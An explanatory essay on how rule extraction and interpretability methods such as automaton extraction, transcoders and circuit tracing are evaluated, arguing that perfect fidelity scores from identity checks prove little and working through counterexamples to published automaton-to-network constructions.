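# Testing symbolic models extracted from neural networks: why perfect agreement with the source can prove little

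## What is extracted from a network, and what a test of it should tell us

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network, the *source network*, into a symbolic model that people can read and that should behave as the network does. This *extracted model*, or symbolic surrogate, may be a finite automaton, a list of rules, a formula or a short program. Researchers have been extracting models from networks that read sequences since around 1990, and they usually report how often the extracted model agrees with the source network to show that the extraction worked.

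A network trained on strings of 0s and 1s to accept those with an even number of 1s may have thousands of weights, and a person who looks through them will not find a counting rule. If the extraction goes well, the extracted model has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches state on every 1, stays in the same state on every 0, and accepts if it finishes in "even". As it reads the string 0110, it passes through even, odd, even, even, and accepts.

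A machine of this kind is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It has finitely many states, reads a string symbol by symbol, and accepts or rejects it. Formally, it is a tuple $\langle \Sigma, Q, q_0, F, \delta \rangle$ of an alphabet, a set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states and a transition function. Here $\Sigma = \{0,1\}$, $Q = \{\text{even}, \text{odd}\}$, $q_0 = \text{even}$, $F = \{\text{even}\}$, and $\delta$ changes the state on a 1 and does not change it on a 0.

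Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, extracted an automaton this way from a recurrent neural network (RNN), which keeps a vector of activations and updates it after each symbol. They trained the network on all strings up to length 10. Each distinct vector it reached became a state of the automaton. They found the transitions by feeding in one more symbol, and labelled each state with the network's output at that vector. Two strings that lead to the same vector share a state, because the network will respond identically to whatever symbols follow. By the end of training, every transition led to a state already found, so the automaton was finite. It had far more than two states, but when they merged the redundant ones, they got the two-state machine above.

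Other kinds of model can be extracted too. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) mentions weighted and probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models, and adds a kind of automaton that can read an infinite alphabet, such as vectors of decimal numbers. D'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, describe the search for logical rules that accurately describe a trained network's reasoning. The extracted model can also be a formula, such as a linear equation fitted to the network's outputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The programs are a few lines long and written in a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

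People want symbolic models of a network because they can inspect them, verify them and use them to explain what the network does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical evaluation of rule extraction from recurrent neural networks*, point to credit scoring and medical diagnosis, where a model may need validation before use. But an auditor who trusts an extracted automaton without cause could approve it while the network, which may behave differently, goes on making the decisions. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, note that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation, and that this can strengthen trust in a flawed model.

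### Three comparisons that go by similar names

A test can compare the extracted model with the source network, or compare either of them with the task. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the extracted model gives the same output as the source network. *Task accuracy* is the share of inputs on which either the extracted model or the source network gives the correct answer for the task, measured separately for each.

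Suppose the network in the example never learned to count. It accepts any string that ends in 0. A competent extraction again gives a two-state DFA, but the state records only the last symbol. Four strings are enough to pull the scores apart:

| String | Correct answer | Source network | Extracted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 | accept | accept | accept |
| 10 | reject | accept | accept |
| 111 | reject | reject | reject |
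| 11 | accept | reject | reject |

Fidelity is 100% and task accuracy is 50%. The extraction has not failed, since it accurately describes a bad network, but the 100% fidelity is not evidence that either model can tell odd from even.

For accept-or-reject outputs, fidelity limits how much the two models' task accuracies can differ. If fidelity on a set of strings is $F$, the models disagree on a share $1-F$ of them, so their accuracies on that set can differ by at most $1-F$. With numerical outputs the constraint is looser. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula matched the network with an $R^2$ (roughly the share of variation that a model accounts for) of 0.92. On the real costs, the network scored 0.87 and the formula 0.67, worse than the 0.78 of a linear model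 fitted directly to the data. The formula missed only a small part of the variation in the network's predictions, but that part included much of what made the network accurate.

An extracted model can also be more accurate than its source. If the network misclassifies two strings in a hundred and the extracted DFA computes parity perfectly, fidelity is 98% and task accuracy is 100%, and any change to the DFA that raises fidelity lowers accuracy. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and argued that the choice of measure depends on the purpose. Accuracy is the right measure for someone using the network to find good rules about the world, and fidelity for someone trying to understand the network.

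The literature uses "accuracy" both for fidelity and for agreement with the correct labels. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) reports the "accuracy" of its automata with respect to the trained network, which is fidelity. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses "accuracy" for scores against the correct labels. The "match accuracy" of Huang and colleagues is a demanding form of fidelity, because the program's top prediction must equal the network's at every position in the string on which the network was graded in training. They call a program faithful if its match accuracy is at least 90%.

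Sometimes the mix-up leads to an unsupported conclusion. A Technion summary of automaton extraction lists, under "faithful extraction", cases in which the DFA perfectly matched the target language, and takes the match as confirmation that the network had learned that language. That follows only if the DFA also agrees with the network on every string, and the method described there checks this only by sampling random strings. A perfect test score for the network doesn't prove that it learned the language either. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but it also accepted "25.net", which is not an email address.

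### Samples, domains and inner workings

Fidelity is always measured on some set of inputs. *Equivalence* is agreement on every input in a stated domain. A laptop can compare two models on all 2,047 binary strings of length 10 or less, counting the empty one, but the models may still differ on strings of length 11. A few methods offer a proof for the whole domain. For example, Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, show that their rule lists give the network's prediction on any input. Most studies report only the percentage of agreement on a sample of inputs.

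It is easy to mistake perfect agreement on a test set for equivalence. Wang and colleagues define an automaton and a network as equivalent only if there is no string on which they disagree. They also report a "success rate", which they describe as the share of trials that yield a DFA identical to the true one. But their formula counts the trials in which the DFA scored 100% on the test set, which a DFA that differs from the true one may also do.

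How many other models would pass depends on the test, and a perfect match on a finite set of strings can be easy to achieve. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) points out that a standard state-merging algorithm can produce an automaton that matches a given finite set perfectly. A cruder method is to give every string its own state in a branching tree. Van Rossem and Saxe saw roughly this partway through training, when the automaton they extracted was a complete tree that fitted the training strings but contained no general rule. Some of their networks, given too little data or initial weights that were too large, never got beyond this stage. They fitted every training string but performed at chance on strings of length 100.

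The score depends on which inputs are tested, even when the two models stay fixed. In Eshbaugh's housing experiment, for example, the linear formula's agreement with the network was about 0.65 on homes in the middle 80% of the income range but 0.29 on the poorest tenth. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes the same point about surrogates fitted around a single prediction.

Even full equivalence concerns only outputs. Van Rossem and Saxe's two-state machine and the larger automaton they first extracted from the network accept exactly the same strings, yet only the larger one describes the states the network passes through. Its extra states are redundant for predicting what the network will answer, but not for explaining how it reaches that answer. *ReasonX* (2026) gives a small example from outside neural networks, using two decision trees that classify people by income. One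 learned directly from the data, and the other is a surrogate for a more complex model. Both correctly put the same person in the high-income class, so their outputs agree perfectly on that person. Both trees used capital gains, but one also relied on age and the other on education.

Calling an extracted model good can mean that it agrees with the network on the strings tested, that it agrees on all strings, or that it works the way the network works. These claims need different evidence.

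### What a pass is worth

A result supports a claim only to the extent that the result would have been less likely if the claim were false. This idea belongs to the theory of severe testing, which the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo developed from a term of Karl Popper's. In *Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2019), Mayo argues that when a method is practically guaranteed to find agreement with a claim, whether or not the claim is true, the result is "bad evidence, no test". Under the same theory, a claim gains support when it survives a test that was highly capable of exposing its flaws.

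Mayo describes a related case, in which cancer trials at Duke University relied on a model meant to predict how patients would respond to chemotherapy. A student objected that the developers had kept only the samples that fitted the model best in validation, removing more than half of the total. When researchers elsewhere kept the training and test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance. The original validation had produced a good score, but would have done so even for a useless model.

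For a test that an extraction either passes or fails, one can write the standard as a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{extraction good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{extraction bad})}$$

Bayes' rule says that the odds on a good extraction after a pass equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio, the probability that a good extraction passes divided by the probability that a bad one does. Suppose someone gives an extraction a 30% chance of being good, which is odds of 3 to 7, and it passes a test that 95% of good extractions pass. If only 5% of bad ones pass, the ratio is 19, the odds become 57 to 7, and the 30% rises to 89%. If 95% of bad ones pass too, the ratio is 1, the odds stay at 3 to 7, and the person learns nothing from the pass. The limiting case is an *identity check*, in which both sides of the comparison are the same object or are derived from it in the same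 way. Good and bad extractions then both pass with probability 1, as long as the code runs correctly.

Mayo would object to this use of odds. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) distinguishes well-tested claims from highly probable ones, and multiplying odds is a way to find probable ones. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) builds a similar ratio for significance tests but calls it only "severity-like", because Mayo's notion also considers which specific error the test was probing. From the other side, *Error and Inference* (2011) asks why a Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio between hypotheses, would not serve as well as Mayo's preferred tools. The dispute matters a good deal in statistics but less here, because both sides would dismiss a pass that would have happened whether or not the claim was true.

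The denominator of this ratio is harder to determine. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that severe testing gives no general method for calculating the probability of a result if the hypothesis is false. Extraction has the same difficulty, because an extracted model can be faulty in endlessly many ways, each with its own probability of passing the test. We can, however, specify a particular fault and calculate the ratio against that.

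If the source network computes parity correctly at every length, one faulty extraction would be a DFA that counts 1s correctly for the first ten symbols and ignores the rest (21 states are enough). This DFA and the correct one both score 100% on the full set of 2,047 strings up to length 10, so the ratio for that test is exactly 1. Ten random strings of length 20 are a much better test. The faulty DFA gets each one right only if the last ten symbols contain an even number of 1s, which has probability 1/2, so it passes all ten with probability 1/1024. The correct DFA always passes, so the ratio is 1,024. But the same ten strings give a ratio of 1 against a DFA that stops counting after fifty symbols, because it also gets them all right.

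## How agreement can be guaranteed before the test is run

Longer strings would expose the DFA that stops counting after fifty symbols. Changing or adding strings can't make an identity check informative, because its two sides agree on every string.

When people compare a thing with itself, they usually do so by accident. The pipeline from a network to a published score has many steps, and the same table, function or recording can easily enter it twice.

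### Reading back what someone wrote in

A *round trip* begins with a known automaton. Someone builds a network from it, reads an automaton back from the weights, and compares the two. For the parity DFA, the network needs one unit for "even", one for "odd", and a table of weights for each symbol. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if the symbol takes state $i$ to state $j$, and 0 otherwise:

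$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The unit for the current state has the value 1 and the other has the value 0. When the network reads a symbol, it multiplies these values by that symbol's table, which moves the 1 to the next state. To extract a DFA, we treat every weight above 0.5 as a transition. This gives back the table we started from, so the DFA agrees with the network on every string.

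The same happens with any table. If the builder mistypes and makes a 1 lead from "odd" to "odd", the extracted DFA has the same mistake and still scores 100%. The extraction method may also be useless on the trained networks it is meant for. A cut-off at 0.5 works here because each state has its own unit and every weight is 0 or 1. Training usually spreads a state over many units, with weights like 0.37 or −1.2, and the same cut-off would rarely yield an automaton there. Both this method and one that works on trained networks pass the round trip with probability 1, so no round-trip score, including the 100% of Dhayalkar's automaton networks, shows what training produces or whether the method can find states that nobody put in a known place.

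### Labels from the same code

Researchers score an extracted model against *reference labels*, the answers that count as right. If the same code produces both the labels and the predictions, a mistake in it affects both alike. Suppose a researcher writes a function that checks whether a string has an even number of 1s, uses it to label the test strings, and calls it again inside the extracted program. Because of a bug, the function skips the last symbol, so it accepts 111 and rejects 11. Both answers are wrong, but the labels contain the same errors, so the program scores 100% without the test having checked the function.

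Programmers know this as a tautological test. *Tautologies in Tests* (2016), a blog post, starts with a test that checks whether the absolute value of −1 equals the absolute value of −1. In a more realistic example, a test checks that a processed message contains the right time, but gets the expected time from the program's own formatting function. If someone replaces that function with one that returns nothing, the test still passes. The post recommends working out the expected answer by hand or with a different algorithm, and breaking the code to see whether the test fails. It adds that a sensible programmer might still write such a test to avoid a failure every time someone changes the date format.

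Sometimes the two sides share only a vocabulary, and this raises the score without fixing it. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, work with networks in which every connection carries a learnable function of one variable. Their method, S2KAN, offers the network a dictionary of familiar functions such as sine and logarithm during training. They then measure "symbolic fidelity", the share of active connections whose function a short formula can closely match. (This differs from fidelity as defined earlier, because it does not compare the outputs of two models.)

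If sine is in both the training dictionary and the list of functions allowed in the formulas, a connection that has learned a sine passes automatically, whether or not the data follow a sine. Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that such functions are "expressible by construction" and that the overlap can favour their method. They also point out that a network with no active connections gets a score of 1 by convention, which is "not evidence of symbolic recovery". The comparison is still informative, because an ordinary network's free-form curves can pass if they are simple enough, and S2KAN can fall back on free-form curves and fail. When both learned the function $\sin(x)/x$, the ordinary network was accurate but scored 0%, and S2KAN scored 100%. This result supports the claim that S2KAN learns functions people can write down, but it is much weaker evidence that those functions are the right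 ones.

### Scoring a record on what it recorded

There are fifteen binary strings of length 3 or less, counting the empty one. A tree with one state per string can store any of the $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible sets of yes-or-no answers to them. If we record a network's fifteen answers in the tree and then score the tree on the same strings, it gets 100%. It would also get 100% if the answers came from coin flips. The test leaves out longer strings, such as 0110, for which the tree has no answer. Similarly, a program that reproduces an agent's recorded actions gets a perfect score on that recording, however it would behave in other situations.

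Replay is harder to spot when the record is a trained model. A *transcoder* is a simplified replacement for one layer of a network. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input using many units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute directly to the outputs of later layers.

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that they knew exactly how it worked. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes "$a$ differs from $b$, and $c$ differs from $d$" in two steps. The first layer detects differences with four neurons such as $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The second layer adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again, which gives 1 if both pairs differ and 0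 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all sixteen possible inputs, with 32 features available per layer. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but it had learned a lookup table. Four features detected the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and four more handled the cases in which one of the pairs matches. It used no second-layer features, although the real network cannot compute the answer without its second-layer neuron. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, also reproduced the outputs perfectly.

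The sixteen inputs are the whole domain here, so the perfect score shows that the transcoder is equivalent to the network on that domain, but it gives no evidence about the steps in between. A reader of the post suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1. With $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, for example, the hand-built network outputs 1, although $c$ and $d$ are equal. The sixteen training cases don't determine what the transcoder would output there.

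A transcoder can memorise something that its source has not. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately, as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. With random data, the transcoders found these two terms. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, a transcoder developed a feature just for that point, although the network treats it like any other. Olah calls the note very preliminary, but the mechanism is simple. Training penalised the transcoder for using many features at once, and using one special feature incurs a smaller penalty than using three general ones. The shortcut would also score well on fresh test data that contained the same repeated point.

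### Adding the leftover error back in

Researchers at Anthropic developed cross-layer transcoders to study language models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used them to replace a model's MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each position in the text separately). The result is a "replacement model" with parts that are easier to interpret. But the transcoder does not reproduce the MLPs perfectly, so when the researchers study a particular prompt, they record by how much each reconstruction misses and add the difference back in. If an MLP outputs $y$ and the transcoder outputs $\hat{y}$, the corrected output is

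$$\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y.$$

They also hold attention, the part of the model that moves information between positions, to the pattern it had in the original. Every activation and output then exactly matches the original model's.

The equation holds for any transcoder output $\hat{y}$. If the MLP outputs 5 and a good transcoder outputs 4.2, the correction is 0.8. If an untrained transcoder outputs −17, the correction is 22 and the total is again 5. A transcoder that always outputs 0 matches just as well, because the correction then equals the MLP's entire output. The match is therefore guaranteed however bad the transcoder is, so it does not test the transcoder's quality.

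The agreement also holds only for the given input, because the corrections are specific to that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. On another prompt, the MLP might output 3 and the transcoder 2.9, and adding the old correction of 0.8 would give 3.7 instead of 3.

Ameisen and colleagues write that the exact match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. Their attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another, show the corrections as *error nodes*. These nodes influence others but receive no influence themselves, so the graphs cannot show what produced them. In one example, a user asks the model for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph cannot show where the refusal came from, even though the corrected model's output matches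 the original's on this prompt.

The simplest way to make the comparison informative is to leave the corrections out. Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model without corrections, and its most likely next word-piece matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy cases. A transcoder that always output 0 would be very unlikely to reach 50%, so the result is informative even though it falls well short of an exact match. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same kind of test to an image generator. Small errors in each block can add up to a substantial change in the picture, so it replaces all 32 MLPs at once, without corrections, and compares the images for 512 prompts.

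One can also keep the error nodes and measure how much they contribute. Ameisen and colleagues use a "replacement score", which is roughly the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features rather than ending at an error node. On one prompt, their cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and a set of single-layer transcoders scored 0.37. This measure also has a trivial maximum. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) note in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a model's original MLPs score 1.0. They have no reconstruction error, but they simplify nothing, so the score means little unless one also knows how many units are active.

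Finally, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and checked whether the attribution graph had predicted which other features would respond most. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made matching changes in the corrected replacement model and the original, which match exactly when left alone. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

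Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar gap in other models. They compared Jacobians, which describe how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. For one transcoder, the alignment with the MLP's Jacobian was about 0.3 out of 1, and nearly all of that came from features that closely resembled single neurons of the original. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. They also found that a pruned set of the model's own neurons, after a little extra training, matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. A low reconstruction error therefore does not reliably indicate even similar behaviour.

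### Networks that are formulas by design

In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. The value of "$x$ and $y$" is $\max(0, x+y-1)$, and the value of "$x$ or $y$" is $\min(1, x+y)$. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains networks whose neurons add up their weighted inputs and limit the total to between 0 and 1. Training also pushes the weights towards −1, 0 or 1, which Leandro calls crystallization. A neuron with two inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes exactly "$x$ and $y$". For inputs of 0.7 and 0.6, the neuron and the formula both give 0.3, because both calculate $0.7 + 0.6 - 1$.

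Leandro writes that if every neuron has such a form, "the network is the formula". Testing the formula against the network then means evaluating the same expression twice. That comparison cannot fail, so it cannot show whether training finds a useful formula.

Leandro tested this by training networks on the truth tables of two known formulas. One training method recovered the first formula in 1 of 10 runs and the second in 5 of 10. Another method crystallized in every run, but on the second formula all ten of its networks output 0 for every input, so the formula "always false" describes them with 100% fidelity. On MONK-3, a standard classification puzzle, all ten runs of one method crystallized. One run gave a two-variable formula that was right on 97.2% of the test cases, but the average accuracy across the ten runs was 71.4%.

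Some crystallized neurons do not correspond to a single "and" or "or". For these, Leandro searches for the closest formula, which may still disagree with the neuron. He measures agreement as $\lambda = e^{-\text{MAE}}$, where MAE is the average absolute difference between the two outputs on a grid of truth values. This scale is lenient, because outputs lie between 0 and 1 and even a formula that is as wrong as possible everywhere scores about 0.37. A formula that is off by 0.1 on average scores 0.90.

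### What identity checks are good for

If correct code always passes, a single failure proves that something is wrong with the code or the arithmetic. That makes an identity check a cheap way to find mistakes, though it still needs a suitable example. Suppose the program that reads the weights mixes up rows and columns. A round trip with the parity DFA will not reveal this, because both of its tables stay the same when rows and columns trade places. The DFA that accepts strings ending in 0 is a better choice. On a 0, both of its states lead to "ends in 0":

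$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{becomes} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The faulty program returns an automaton in which one state leads to two places and the other leads nowhere, and the check fails.

Rounding can also make a round trip fail. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a unit that should switch on only above 0.3 will wrongly switch on at that sum. When engineers convert a network to a format with fewer digits per weight, they want the two versions to agree, and a mismatch shows that the conversion lost something. The corrections in circuit tracing also make mismatches informative, because they give the replacement model and the original the same starting activations. Any difference after a perturbation then comes from how the two models respond to it.

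Researchers who work on inverse problems have argued about such tests for decades. They infer causes from measurements, such as the shape of an object from the waves it scatters, and often test their methods on simulated measurements. Using the same model to simulate the data and to invert them is called the *inverse crime*. Wirgin's *The inverse crime* traces the term to a 1992 textbook by David Colton and Rainer Kress, who warned that the practice leads to "trivial inversion" and wanted the simulation to have "no connection" to the method under test. *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of using one computational grid for both steps, which can produce perfect reconstructions from noise-free data. The chapter still recommends starting with simulated data, because the source of an error can be very hard to find with real measurements.

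Wirgin defends the inverse crime by arguing that it can reveal when a problem has more than one solution. To put numbers into one of Wirgin's examples, suppose the true value is 0.3 and the model turns a value $v$ into the measurement $v - v^2$, so the measurement is 0.21. Inverting with the same model gives both 0.3 and 0.7, and a single measurement cannot show which is the true value. Inverting with a different, linear model gives only 0.21, which is wrong by 30%.

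A round trip can reveal the same problem in an encoding. If someone stored the parity DFA by adding its two tables together, every weight would be 1. A DFA that checks for an even number of 0s would produce the same weights, so no extraction method could determine which DFA was encoded. Wirgin also remarks that nobody can commit the inverse crime with real measurements, because nobody knows the exact model that produced them. In extraction, the counterpart of real measurements is a network whose weights were learned from examples rather than set by hand.

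### Three questions to ask of a perfect score

Three questions usually reveal an identity check: where did the reference labels come from, what could have differed between the two sides of the comparison, and which wrong extracted model would have scored lower? The last question takes the most work to answer because someone has to name a wrong model or, better, build one and run it through the test.

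Suppose an attribution graph of a language model shows feature A exciting feature B, and B exciting feature C. To test this with a perturbation experiment, researchers suppress A in the original model and observe B and C. They then judge the graph against the original model's response, which is independent of the graph.

But when Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, A's output reaches B's input only through fixed linear weights, the same weights they used to draw the arrow from A to B. They write that such direct links are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is certain if the intervention extends exactly to B's layer. The test of such a link therefore had little or no chance of failing, and links of this kind may have raised the 0.72 correlation. The informative result is C's response, which depends on how the original model processes the change in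 B, so a graph with a false arrow from B to C could still fail.

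## A worked case: networks built from automata that score 100%

In a series of papers, Sahil Dhayalkar turns automata into neural networks and reports that the two agree on every test string. The formulas are simple enough to work through by hand, so readers can compare what the networks would compute with the reported scores.

*Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines* (Dhayalkar, 2025) covers nondeterministic automata, in which one symbol can lead from a state to several others. Such an automaton accepts a string if at least one path ends in an accepting state. The network keeps a vector of 0s and 1s that marks every state the automaton could be in. When the network reads a symbol, a unit switches on if a transition for that symbol leads to it from at least one unit that was on. This works like the parity network above, except that several units can be on at once.

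In 2026 Dhayalkar extended the construction to *alternating automata*, whose states come in two types. From an existential state, at least one successor must accept the rest of the string. From a universal state, all successors must accept it. The network again has one unit per state, and on each symbol it computes

$$v_i^{\text{new}} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_j T_{ij} v_j - \beta_i \ge 0, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

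The weight $T_{ij}$ is 1 if the symbol takes state $j$ to state $i$, and 0 if not. The bias $\beta_i$ is 0.5 if state $i$ is existential, so one active predecessor is enough to switch the unit on. If state $i$ is universal, the bias is $d - 0.5$, where $d$ is the number of transitions into the state on that symbol, so all $d$ predecessors must be active. The network accepts if at least one accepting state is on at the end. Some automata also have *empty moves*, which change the state without reading a symbol. The network handles these with a further update that it repeats until the vector stops changing.

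### From a random automaton to a network and back

Dhayalkar generated a random automaton for each of five random seeds. The small set-up has 20 states, six letters and 500 test strings of up to 50 letters. The large one has 1,000 states, 62 letters and 10,000 test strings of up to 2,000 letters. The parameter count given for the large network, 2,532,800, fits 200 states rather than the stated 1,000. Each state is universal or existential with equal probability, and half of the states accept.

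In the first comparison (section 6.3), a program copies the automaton into the network's weights and biases without any training. It then runs the network on the test strings and compares the network's decisions with the automaton's. The score was 1.0000 in both set-ups, with a standard deviation of 0.0000 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.0000 to 1.0000. The interval reflects only how much the score varies across the five seeds, each of which produces a different random automaton. If the construction is exact, the score can't vary, so the interval's zero width doesn't show that the measurement was precise.

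Section 6.5 tests equivalence in two directions. The forward test repeats the comparison just described. For the reverse test, the program builds a network from a random automaton, then recovers the transitions by applying a cut-off to the weights and infers each state's type from its bias. Compared with the original on the same test strings, the recovered automaton again scored 1.0000.

The reverse test converts an automaton into a network and back, then compares the two automata. The network only stores the weights in between and never has to process a string, so the test would give the same result even if the network computed something quite different from the automaton. The printed formulas do produce such networks for some automata.

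### A one-letter string that the network gets wrong

Take an automaton with three states, $q_0$, $q_1$ and $q_2$, that starts in $q_0$. The state $q_0$ leads to both $q_1$ and $q_2$ on the letter "a". The automaton has no other transitions and no empty moves. The state $q_0$ is universal, and only $q_1$ accepts.

Under Dhayalkar's definition of an alternating automaton (Definition 3.1), the automaton rejects the string "a". The string ends after that letter, and because $q_0$ is universal, the automaton would accept only if both $q_1$ and $q_2$ were accepting states, but $q_2$ is not.

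The network of Theorem 4.3, which is supposed to simulate the automaton exactly, accepts "a". It starts with only $q_0$ on. When it reads the letter, $q_1$ receives a sum of 1 from its single predecessor. Subtracting the bias of 0.5 leaves 0.5, so the unit switches on. Since $q_1$ is an accepting state, the network accepts. The unit for $q_2$ also switches on, but this doesn't change the result, because one active accepting state is enough.

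The definition combines a state's successors, but the network combines its predecessors. If $q_0$ is universal, the "and" should apply to the transitions that leave it, but the network applies "and" to the transitions that enter it, and there are none. The vector after "a" has both $q_1$ and $q_2$ on, but it does not record whether one or both must accept. This problem does not arise if all states are existential, because the automaton then needs only one path from the start to an accepting state, which can be traced from either end. The construction is therefore sound for nondeterministic automata, but not when it is extended to universal states.

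The network can also reject a string that the automaton accepts. Suppose $q_0$ leads only to $q_1$, which is universal and accepting, and that $q_2$, which the automaton never reaches, also has a transition to $q_1$. The automaton accepts "a". In the network, the unit for $q_1$ has a bias of 1.5 because $q_0$ and $q_2$ both count as predecessors. Only $q_0$ is active, so the result is −0.5, the unit stays off, and the network rejects the string.

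Dhayalkar also tested the gates one by one. For every neuron, a program tried each possible number of active predecessors and confirmed that the bias gave "or" or "and" as intended. This test also scored 1.0000. For an "or" gate, it amounts to checking that $k - 0.5$ is at least 0 exactly when the whole number $k$ is at least 1. The gates work, but they are attached to the wrong transitions, and testing gates individually cannot reveal that error.

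A network of the same size could simulate the automaton correctly by reading the string from the end. It would start with the accepting states on, and at each letter switch a state on if enough of its *successors* are on. In the three-state example, only $q_1$ is on at the start. The universal state $q_0$ has two successors, so its bias is 1.5. Its sum is only 1, so it stays off and the network correctly rejects "a".

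### Two automata with the same weights

On the round trip, a state's type cannot be determined from its bias if only one transition leads into the state. In that case $d = 1$, so a universal state has a bias of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, the same as an existential state.

Sometimes that makes a difference. Suppose an automaton has two states, of which only $q_1$ accepts, and "a" leads from $q_0$ to both $q_0$ and $q_1$. If $q_0$ is existential, the automaton accepts "a", because one successor accepts. If $q_0$ is universal, it rejects "a", because $q_0$ is also a successor and does not accept. Yet each state has exactly one incoming transition, so both automata give the same weights and biases for "a". A program that reads these numbers must return the same automaton in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. Adding the parity tables together in the section above lost information in the same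 way.

A strict round trip could therefore have failed here, which would have exposed the ambiguity. The score of 1.0000 does not show that the ambiguity is absent, because the program may have found a state's type from another letter on which two or more transitions lead to it, or it may have got some types wrong without changing the answer on any sampled string.

### Probabilities that add up to more than 1

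In a probabilistic automaton, a symbol leads from each state to several others with given probabilities. *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Dhayalkar, 2025) represents the automaton's current state as a vector containing the probability of being in each state. As in the parity network, each symbol has a table that multiplies the vector, but the entries are now probabilities and each row sums to 1. The probability of acceptance is the total probability of the accepting states at the end, and the automaton accepts if this exceeds 0.5.

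Without empty moves, this is correct. One of the tests compares the network's vector with the result of the forward algorithm, a standard calculation for hidden Markov models. For each state, the algorithm multiplies the probability of having been in each possible previous state by the probability of the transition from it, then adds up the results. The network computes the same sum when it multiplies its vector by a table, and the two agreed perfectly.

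Empty moves complicate matters. After each symbol, the network must account for the moves that the automaton might make without reading anything, a step called the closure. Let $p$ be the current vector, $T$ the table of empty moves and $n$ the number of states. In the proof of Proposition 4.7, the closure is

$$p\,(I + T + T^2 + \dots + T^{n-1}),$$

where $I$ leaves the vector unchanged. In the proof that networks and automata are equivalent, Dhayalkar takes the rows of $T$ to sum to 1. Multiplying by $T$ then keeps the total probability at 1, so each of the $n$ terms contributes a total of 1, and together they come to $n$.

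If every state accepts, the automaton should accept every string with probability 1. But the formula gives the empty string a "probability" of $n$, which is 6 in the small set-up and 50 in the large one. Each symbol adds another closure, which multiplies the result by $n$ again, so a two-letter string in the small set-up gets $6^3 = 216$. This happens because the sum counts a path once for every state it passes through, although the automaton stops in only one of them.

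Lemma 4.6 defines the closure differently. It replaces $p$ by $pT$, with values capped at 1, again and again until nothing changes. With two states, the two definitions can already lead to opposite decisions. Suppose that an empty move always takes the first state to the second, that the second leads only to itself, and that the automaton starts in the first:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad p = (1, 0).$$

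Under the lemma, all the probability moves to the second state, which gives $(0, 1)$. The proposition's sum is $(1,0) + (0,1) = (1,1)$. If only the first state accepts, the empty string has acceptance probability 0 under the lemma and 1 under the proposition, so it is rejected in the first case and accepted in the second.

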